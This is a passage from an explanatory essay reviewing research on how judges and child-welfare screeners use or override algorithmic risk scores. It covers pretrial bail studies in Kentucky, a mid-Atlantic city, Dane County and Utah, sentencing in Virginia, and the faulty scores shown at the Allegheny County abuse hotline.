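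A second comparison looks only at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone who scores 13 is about as risky as someone who scores 14, but after June 2011 only the first had a recommendation for release. Just below the line, defendants were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than defendants just above it. The recommendation cannot take credit for all of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves the effect of the recommendation:

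12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points.

Judges released only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

Discussing the risk level was optional until the law made it compulsory. If some judges had been deciding without it, part of the 6.2 points could come from hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had heard the level before the law, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. A "low" label increased leniency by 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 points before it. If judges who heard the level reacted to it in the same way in both periods, they heard it in about 80% (7.9/9.9) of cases before the law.

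That figure limits how much the new information could have mattered. Before the law, judges heard the risk label in 80% of cases, and the label explained at most the whole 6.5-point gap at the line between moderate and high risk. Hearing the label therefore had an effect of at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. Telling judges the label in the other 20% of cases would add at most 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase in leniency of 30% to 40%.

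This range understates the uncertainty. It allows for some judges not having heard the level, but not for chance variation in the estimates, and the pre-law estimates rest on a short period. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could also be due to chance. Albright's simpler test is more persuasive. It looks at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had zero risk points. Judges can see that these defendants are low-risk without a score, yet about a third of them received money bail before the law. After the law, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

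### Less blame for a release that goes wrong

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release. In Albright's model, the judge weighs two personal costs. Let B be the cost to the judge of a lenient decision that goes wrong and J the cost to the judge of keeping someone in jail. Let m be the probability that the defendant misses court or is rearrested after a lenient decision, and d the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail. Money bail is the less costly choice for the judge when

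mB > dJ, which rearranges to m > dJ/B.

This is like the cut-off D/L for bail, except that it weighs consequences for the judge and money bail does not always lead to detention. If d is one half and B is five times J, the cut-off is 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the cut-off rises to 20%, and a defendant with a 15% risk is released without paying, even though the judge has learned nothing new about that defendant.

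Albright argues that if recommendations worked only by conveying information, this one should have changed nothing, because judges already had the risk levels. The argument is not conclusive, because the word "moderate" comes with no percentage, and a judge might have inferred from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were less risky than the label suggested. The result for people with zero risk points counts against this explanation, since judges could already see that they were low-risk.

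Other explanations are harder to rule out. Judges may have felt they should do what the legislature asked, or they may have disliked having to give a reason, however short. Either motive would produce the same pattern in the data without any fear of blame.

Some separate evidence suggests that blame matters. Albright cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Judges in New York have told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Going against a warning may also expose a person to more blame. A school therapist, asked about software that flags patients as high-risk, said, "and you're just going to let them go?" Protection from blame probably explains part of what happened in Kentucky, but the evidence there does not show how much.

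The change also does not amount to over-reliance on the score. The recommendation expressed the legislature's view of how much risk to accept, and a judge could reasonably adopt that view without trusting the score any more than before. Many judges did not adopt it. The share of defendants released without money bail rose 15 points from 31%, so judges were still setting money bail for about half of those whom the law recommended releasing without it.

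### Back to old habits

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same law before Albright did and followed its effects for longer. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 as judges, in Stevenson's words, "were going back to their prior ways."

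In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that the share of defendants who were actually free before trial rose only slightly, less than these figures suggest. This may be partly because some people who avoided money bail under the new law could have paid it under the old one. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased, which is unsurprising because the law mainly raised the cut-off for how much risk judges accept. A more accurate score, unlike a higher cut-off, can in principle let a court release more people without more crime, by helping it choose whom to release.

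The return to old habits is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on blame, because the law stayed in force and judges in 2016 could still have said that they were following its recommendation. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, summarises Stevenson's finding as a sharp rise in judges' use of scores and an equally sharp fall as bureaucratic support waned. That would suggest that judges had been responding to attention from administrators. They may also have found the protection from blame weaker than they had hoped. Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so some of the decline happened under a different score, and Albright's data end just before the switch.

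Research on other courts gives little reason to expect large or lasting effects. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They see no sign of over-reliance. The first randomised trial in a working court, with 1,891 cases, found no significant difference in error rates between judges who received the Public Safety Assessment and those who did not. An older analysis of 22 observational studies found that scores multiplied the odds of incarceration by 0.63. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that would lower the share to 39%. This is not a trivial drop, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

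These averages combine courts that used scores in different ways. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the effects depend on how judges use the tools. A study that pools bare scores with scores attached to recommendations could easily miss an effect like the one Albright found, especially if that effect fades within a few years.

### How a score can change priorities

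The Kentucky legislature meant to change how much risk judges would accept. A score might have a similar effect without anyone intending it, even without a recommendation. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 online workers. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial. The others considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant to help people who cannot get affordable loans from banks.

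In each task, some participants saw a risk score between 0% and 100%, others saw no score, and none saw a recommendation. The experimenters asked about a quarter of the participants to predict each person's risk and the rest to make a yes-or-no decision. They kept these groups separate because estimating a risk just before deciding would make people think harder about risk. For each defendant or applicant, they used the average prediction to estimate the risk perceived by the participants who made decisions.

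| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of predictions (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Share detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan setting, people who did not see the score greatly overestimated the risk of default. The score corrected much of this, but refusals did not fall. Green and Chen's simulation showed that refusals would have dropped from about 22% to 15% if participants had made the better predictions and kept their original attitude to risk. Instead, participants who saw the score became more cautious at every level of risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

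Better predictions can lead to decisions that serve a loan programme's purpose less well. Suppose an official refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 30%, and refuses one applicant because the official believes the risk is 35%. A score then shows that the true risk is 25%, so the applicant should be approved. But if seeing a default risk on every file makes the official more nervous about default and the official lowers the cut-off to 20%, the applicant is still refused. The official now also refuses a second applicant, whose risk the official had correctly put at 25% all along and whose loan would previously have been approved.

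The participants don't seem to have thought that the stricter cut-off was the right one, or that the score had merely made them take default seriously. When the experimenters asked them afterwards, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. They apparently did not notice that their own decisions had given risk more weight.

Participants who made predictions earned a bonus for accuracy, but those who made decisions did not, so the decision-makers may have given the score less attention. The risk they perceived would then have fallen by less than the predictions suggest, making them look more cautious than they were. This could explain part of the result but probably not all of it, because refusals still varied with the score from one applicant to another. Green and Chen's regression also implies that, when the score left an applicant's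 perceived risk unchanged, participants who saw it refused that applicant about 7 percentage points more often.

In the bail task, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk. They became less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% (by 6.3 percentage points) and more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60% (by 8.7 points). Detention fell overall, and decisions matched defendants' later behaviour slightly better. But Black defendants had higher perceived risks on average, and in the simulations this greater sensitivity to risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

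In Kentucky, racial differences grew for another reason. An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

It is uncertain whether a score changes judges' priorities in the same way. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges gave sentences in simulated cases. Seeing a score made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. The experiment could not show whether the score had changed the judges' estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk.

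### Scores as justification

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched hearings in one of them. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes, though some took only 30 seconds. Judges often began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. They cited the score when it supported their decision, but otherwise said they were ruling "despite" it and gave another reason.

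One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, routinely dismissed scores she thought were too high. She gave the example of a 62-year-old who had a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and a high score because of a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine. Both decisions may have been sensible, since she said the score did not account for weapons. But by her own description, she judged the case herself and then decided whether to give the score any weight.

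This behaviour does not fit the usual categories of deferring to a score or discounting it. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases before looking at the score, and the score happens to agree with her in 60. She cites it in those 60 and explains it away in the other 40. The court's records would show that she followed the score 60% of the time and gave reasons whenever she departed from it, which looks like careful and independent use. But the score changed none of her decisions, so its weight of advice would be zero.

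Sometimes, though, a justification changes what a judge is willing to do. Judge Hall described cases in which a victim wants the defendant locked up and the judge would rather not. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification," he told Esthappan of the score. The score gave him something to tell the victim but did not change his view of the defendant's risk. Without it, he might have set a harsher bail. Albright thinks something similar happened in Kentucky, although there the protection came from an explicit recommendation.

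Interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because the judges were volunteers describing their own conduct. Some of them described ordinary reliance on the score. Judge Brown said that when he arrived in court unprepared, he went straight to the number because he had no time to read the file. The same judge might rely on the score when short of time and use it as a justification at other times.

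The protection is also uneven. Several judges told Esthappan that they dreaded seeing someone they had released in the news for hurting another person, and judges in two of the four counties had to stand for re-election. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high score may suffer politically if the decision turns out to be wrong. Esthappan found no similar political harm to judges who detain defendants with low scores.

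## Judges who override the score

An override is a decision that departs from a score or its recommendation. It is hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions, because a court learns how a defendant would behave if released before trial only by releasing them. Judge Garcia may have been right to set aside the scores she disagreed with, but nobody could check whether she did better than she would have by following them.

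### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants. An algorithm recommends releasing the 80 with the lowest scores and detaining the other 20. The judge also releases 80 people, but detains ten of the low scorers and releases ten high scorers. Of the 70 low scorers the judge releases, seven miss court or commit a crime. Two of the ten high scorers do the same. The misconduct rate among the defendants the judge releases is 9/80, or 11.25%.

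Of the 70 low scorers whose behaviour is known, 7 (10%) committed misconduct. A researcher can't treat that figure as the algorithm's rate, or conclude from it that the judge did worse than the algorithm, because the algorithm would also have released the ten low scorers whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done.

| Why the judge detained the ten low scorers | How many would have offended | Algorithm's true rate | Judge's rate |
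|---|---|---|---|
| On a whim | 1 | 8/80 = 10% | 11.25% |
| Because of threats described in the police reports | 5 | 12/80 = 15% | 11.25% |

The court's records would look the same in both cases, and the naive comparison would put the algorithm's rate at 10%. If the judge is good at spotting dangerous people with low scores, the judge's skill is then wrongly attributed to the algorithm. Calculating the best and worst cases for the ten missing outcomes doesn't settle the matter either, because the algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 8.75% to 21.25%.

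For the comparison to be fair, the judge and the algorithm must also release the same number of people, as they do here. A judge who released 95 of the 100 would probably see more misconduct, even with excellent predictions, because releasing more people means accepting more risk.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those who scored 6, about 16% of the total. Judges generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing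 and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding it in 18% of cases overall. These figures count defendants who could not pay money bail as detained, so some overrides may have depended as much on the defendant's savings as on the judge's intentions.

Judges worked rotating shifts, so for people arrested at the same time and place, getting a strict or a lenient judge was close to chance. The judges therefore faced similar defendants, yet their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. If one judge had released every defendant who scored below some level, no outcomes would be missing for that group, and the group's misconduct rate would show what happens when a court releases everyone below that score.

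When no judge is that lenient, the economists extrapolate. They plot each judge's release rate for these defendants against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a straight line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who released 80% saw a misconduct rate of 12% and judges who released 90% saw 13%, the line would reach 14% at full release. They repeat this for a range of scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate, then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who prefers to release more people, but ranks them as the algorithm does, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

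An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of its usual level. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The judges detained 17% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those they released was 15.9%. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been only 14.7%. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free to commit it.

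The estimated share of judges who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be under half. The 90% figure is more reliable, with a standard error of 6 points. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The algorithm only added up points for facts such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. A machine-learning model using the same facts would have beaten 95% of the judges.

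### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones reliably, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The "high-skill" group included every judge with more than a 10% chance of being better than the algorithm, which is a lenient threshold. Even so, that group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher.

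The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Because both groups treated the facts in the score similarly, the economists conclude that the groups differed in how they used facts the score left out.

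The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither was strongly related to risk. They were more willing than the better judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, though that charge did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, and did particularly badly when they set it. The better judges made more use of supervision and of drug and alcohol conditions. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones were more likely to say that mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford were important, and less likely to say that race was.

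After a hearing for someone arrested for a violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released fewer defendants in unrelated cases. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The additional people detained mostly had low risk scores. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably, though that estimate is imprecise.

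A rule against all overrides would therefore have improved the decisions of most of these judges but worsened those of the best, and a court could not easily have used their résumés to tell the two groups apart.

### The trial in Dane County

Angelova and colleagues had to infer what would have happened without the overrides. Researchers can avoid some of that difficulty by deciding at random when a judge sees the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that did this with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court employees calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The score came with a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return to court. The judge always had a police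 officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes supplied more details.

The results so far cover 1,891 people from the first year of the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on decisions. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not the score was available. But the case counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a first version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give for the same trial show that the overall figure hides two changes in opposite directions:

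| Recommendation | Share given cash bail when the judge did not see the score | Share given cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both groups, and agreement rose from 70% to 76%. Some of this movement may have been a response to the recommendation alone, as in Albright's results from Kentucky. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

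If the score contained useful information, moving towards it should have reduced the judge's errors. There are two kinds of error here. The judge can give a signature bond to a person whom police then arrest again, or can require cash bail from a person who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment offers a way round this. Apart from chance, the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of them in one group, needless cash bail must be lower in that group by the same amount. So

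change in error rate = change in the share of signature bonds followed by an arrest − change in the share of signature bonds not followed by one,

with both shares taken out of all cases. In the 2020 counts, signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.38% of cases without the score to 21.31% with it, and signature bonds without one rose from 52.39% to 53.06%. The change in the error rate is −1.07 − 0.67, or −1.74 percentage points.

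By a rough calculation, the standard error of that figure is 3.7 points, so it is not evidence of an improvement. It is also weak evidence against one, since a true benefit of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from none. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) also found no significant change in the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which used slightly updated data and a more refined method. They did not find that the judge became better at choosing when to override the score. They present these results as an illustration of their method, since most of the trial's data are still to come.

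Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. The trial did not test this, so they could only calculate a range of possible answers, but the recommendations would clearly have led to more needless cash bail. For new arrests, the data show that the judge's decisions were better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. At lower ratios the data do not show which is better, and they do not show that the recommendations were better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

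This doesn't necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic study, because the two teams made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which removes any disagreement about how much risk to accept. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations from Dane County's grid unadjusted, and these called for cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. A stricter cut-off produces more needless bail. If the county had set its grid to recommend cash bail for only the riskiest 25%, the same scores might have matched the judge or done better.

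In four Utah counties, judges were stricter than the recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer trial there with 9,855 cases. When judges did not see the assessment, 52.7% of cases ended in cash bail even though the recommendation would have been release without cash bail. When judges did see it, the figure was 46.1%. Judges who saw the assessment were more lenient but still overrode most of the recommendations to release. The same scoring tool's recommendations were harsher than judges' decisions in one state and more lenient in the other, so neither result shows whether overrides generally make courts harsher.

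### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, and Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The guidelines recommended keeping nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison if they scored below a cut-off. Offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, so the recommendation had some influence, but judges followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered. The scores shifted jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers without reducing the total. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

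In many overrides, judges spared offenders under 23, whose youth adds heavily to the score because young people reoffend more than older ones. Introducing the scores still raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. The final version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

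Some judges may have been harsher on young people than they meant to be. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges described themselves as very familiar with the tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. A judge who thinks young people deserve leniency, but doesn't know that being young raises the score, could follow the score and punish a 20-year-old more severely because of their age.

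### Mistakes, or other aims?

If a judge jails a 45-year-old with a 30% risk of reoffending and spares a 19-year-old with a 40% risk, the decision looks like a mistake when measured by reoffending alone, even if the judge estimated both risks perfectly. Stevenson and Doleac think much of what happened in Virginia was like this, since courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes. They suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail the young, and that earlier research on bail mistook some of this reluctance for bad prediction.

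Angelova and colleagues agree that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, but they reject the argument for bail, because the law in their city allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. If judges were only sparing the young, they should do about as well as the algorithm among defendants of similar age. But when the economists divided defendants by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The judges weren't concentrating on the worst crimes either, because 91% of them still did worse when the economists weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

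These tests could miss a judge's aim if it depends on something absent from the data, such as a sick child at home. But compassion for parents would not explain why judges became harsher towards other defendants after one person's violent crime. Error therefore better explains most of the harm that overrides did in the mid-Atlantic city, while the leniency towards young people in Virginia looks deliberate. A deliberate or consistent pattern is not necessarily legitimate. In the Virginia courts where scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

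*Triage Score* offers a different defence of overrides. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does nothing, but a judge also needs to know what difference an intervention would make. Suppose two defendants have the same score, a 30% chance of rearrest if released without conditions. Supervision would cut the first defendant's risk to 10% but would do nothing for the second, so it makes sense only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose replacing risk scores with ones that compare the likely results and costs of each available decision.

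The argument is sound, but it justifies overrides only by judges who can tell the two defendants apart. Perhaps some of the better mid-Atlantic judges could. But they also imposed drug and alcohol conditions more often, and if those conditions prevented misconduct, they may explain part of the judges' apparent skill at predicting it. Overrides are simpler to justify when the score is faulty, as some scores at a child-abuse hotline were.

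### Learning from some of the cases

Judges might learn from experience when to trust a score if they saw a fair sample of its successes and failures. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of ESMT Berlin built a mathematical model of a decision-maker who lacks such a sample. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes the model through a doctor supervising a machine that advises on decisions such as whether to do a biopsy. The doctor makes the best choice for each patient and revises her opinion of the machine when she finds out whether it was right. She finds out only if she acts, so her opinion doesn't change when she decides against a biopsy.

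De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a doctor may never decide whether the machine is better than she is, and so may regularly overrule it without ever ignoring it completely. In some conditions she may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Neither failure requires disliking machines, so a researcher who saw only the overrides could easily mistake the first for algorithm aversion.

A simpler example than theirs shows how a doctor could hesitate endlessly. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. The machine correctly classifies 90% of the patients with cancer and 90% of those without. The doctor correctly classifies 80% of each group, and her errors are independent of the machine's. She thinks the machine is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 70% of the time). Each biopsy that proves the machine right multiplies her odds that it is good by 0.9/0.7,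 and each one that proves it wrong multiplies them by 0.1/0.3.

She begins by following the machine, which flags 90 patients with cancer and 90 without. Half of her biopsies therefore prove it wrong. After ten typical biopsies, the odds that the machine is good are

(0.9/0.7)⁵ × (0.1/0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.014,

or a chance of about 1.4%, and she goes back to her own judgement.

On her own judgement, she does biopsies on 80 patients with cancer and 180 without. The machine was right about 90% of these people, mostly because it had correctly called healthy patients healthy. Ten typical biopsies now multiply the odds by

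(0.9/0.7)⁹ × (0.1/0.3) ≈ 3.2.

After forty of them, the chance that the machine is good has climbed back to 60%. She starts following it again, is disappointed again, and so on.

The machine was good throughout. The doctor mistakenly expected it to be right in 90% of the biopsies it prompted. Even a good machine would be right in only half of them, because most patients are healthy. A mediocre machine would have been right in about 21%, so the record that made her lose confidence was strong evidence in the machine's favour.

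Judges could easily mistake an accurate risk estimate for a wrong one. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining ten people, each with a 30% risk of rearrest, and a judge releases all of them. If seven are not rearrested, the judge may remember seven occasions when the algorithm was wrong, even though the three rearrests match its estimate.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to miss court or commit crimes. This might help judges notice which facts matter, but it wouldn't show them what the people they detained would have done. The economists could estimate that only by combining the records of 62 judges, some of whom released nearly everyone, and a judge who learns only from their own cases can't make that comparison.

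## Child-abuse hotline workers and faulty scores

A software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, displayed thousands of wrong risk scores to staff who did not know about the fault. Researchers later had the correct scores for comparison, so they could tell which scores had been wrong, which a judge who overrides a risk score usually cannot do.

### How the hotline uses the score

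Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes what happens there when someone reports a concern about a child. If the report alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. Most other reports allege neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. A call screener checks the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. If the county investigates, a caseworker other than the screener visits the home, and in severe cases a court removes the child.

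The records for each referral contain hundreds of items, covering earlier reports, criminal history, public benefits and behavioural health. The hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day, so screeners could not read everything and relied heavily on the allegation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners used to send almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismiss a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

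In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. Each point covers a twentieth of the predicted risks, ranked from lowest to highest, so a 20 means that a child's predicted risk is among the highest, not that harm is likely. The first version combined two models, one estimating the chance that the child would be placed outside the home and the other the chance of another report. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave for any child in the referral.

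If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a flag reading "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. They followed the flag 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

The county has since dropped the second model, because a high chance of another report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. By 2024, the default was to investigate reports scoring 18 to 20 if the household included a child under 16, and to dismiss those scoring 1 to 12 if every child was at least 7. In those cases the screener saw the default instead of the score. Supervisors could override either default and regularly did.

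Investigators never see the score. Screeners almost never learn what happened to a family, whether or not the county investigated, so they get even less feedback than judges do.

### Thousands of wrong scores

When the tool looked up a family's records, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The county discovered the fault some time after the launch and, unusually, made it public. Experimenters have given doctors wrong scores in simulated cases, but doing this at a working hotline would be unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) therefore used the fault as a natural experiment. They compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones and with staff decisions up to December 2017.

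The same three researchers published a fuller analysis under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), which covers 10,946 referrals in which staff had a choice. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22% of them. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most of the errors were small, and only about 10% exceeded five points, but a small error could still remove a flag:

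| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag warranted by the correct score | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag not warranted | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the warranted flags (1,958 of 2,849) never appeared.

Staff did not investigate families with the same displayed score equally often, as they would have if they had simply followed it. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Overall, decisions matched the correct score, which nobody had seen, more closely than the displayed one. Staff investigated referrals that warranted a flag at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

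Many of these investigations seem to have been justified. In the same 11-to-15 range, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Much of this pattern could have arisen even if staff had ignored the tool completely, but their decisions did change when it was introduced. In the 2022 analysis, the share of flag-worthy referrals that they investigated rose from 65% to 77%, while the share for other referrals fell from 61% to 49%. This is puzzling because so many flags were missing. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the displayed scores were still fairly high. They also suggest that introducing the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general, much as scores made Green and Chen's participants give more weight to risk.

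The evidence about scores that were too high is much weaker. Staff investigated 66% of referrals with a displayed flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that staff corrected errors even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But the later analysis contains only 41 mistaken flags, so the 57% rate has a standard error of about 8 points, and the 9-point difference could easily be chance.

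But the later analysis also found hints of automation bias in the cases where disagreeing with the tool took the most effort. Staff investigated wrongly flagged families more often than comparable families without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

### What the screeners could see

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners still had the details of the call and direct access to the county's records. The fault had corrupted the tool's copy of a family's history, but the correct version was still in the system. Many screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led screeners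 to think they didn't need to open the records.

To expose an error in the score, evidence had to be independent of that particular error. The tool calculated the score from the same records the screeners read, but the records still helped because the fault lay in how the tool retrieved them. If a clerk had failed to enter a foster placement, the screener and the tool would both have missed it, and only the call could have revealed the problem.

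A screener could use this evidence without noticing that anything was wrong with the score. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12, but the correct scores are 12 and 18. From the files alone, a screener would also score them 12 and 18. If she averages her own scores with the displayed ones, she ends up at 12 and 15, and is more likely to investigate the second family. In the county's data she would appear to have caught an error, although she treated both displayed scores the same way. The results therefore show that staff combined the score with other evidence, but don't prove that they could tell good scores from bad ones.

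Even so, the hotline findings count against the idea that people stop looking once a machine is monitoring for them. Skitka's students often did stop looking, and missed events when their computer gave no alert. Hotline staff also got no alert when flags were missing, yet they investigated those families about as often as the ones with flags. One likely reason is that screeners had to go through the allegation in every case as part of their job, whereas the students could leave the gauges to the computer.

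Screeners also had the authority to act on what they saw. They could recommend investigating a low-scoring family without permission, but needed explicit approval to dismiss a flagged one. Most of the errors made scores too low, so screeners were free to correct most of the resulting mistakes. Formal authority may not be enough, however. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

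This episode calls for caution because the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict the size of an error from the facts of the case. Families whose scores were too low may have had more alarming allegations than other families with the same correct score. If so, staff may have been responding to obvious danger, and might have missed errors in cases with less alarming allegations. The researchers also know whether families received services only if the county investigated them, so they cannot tell how many children staff wrongly left unprotected.

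The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because some details, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator, changed after the call. A screener who learned such a detail during the call could match the recalculated score without having corrected anything. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that these changes affected the scores much.

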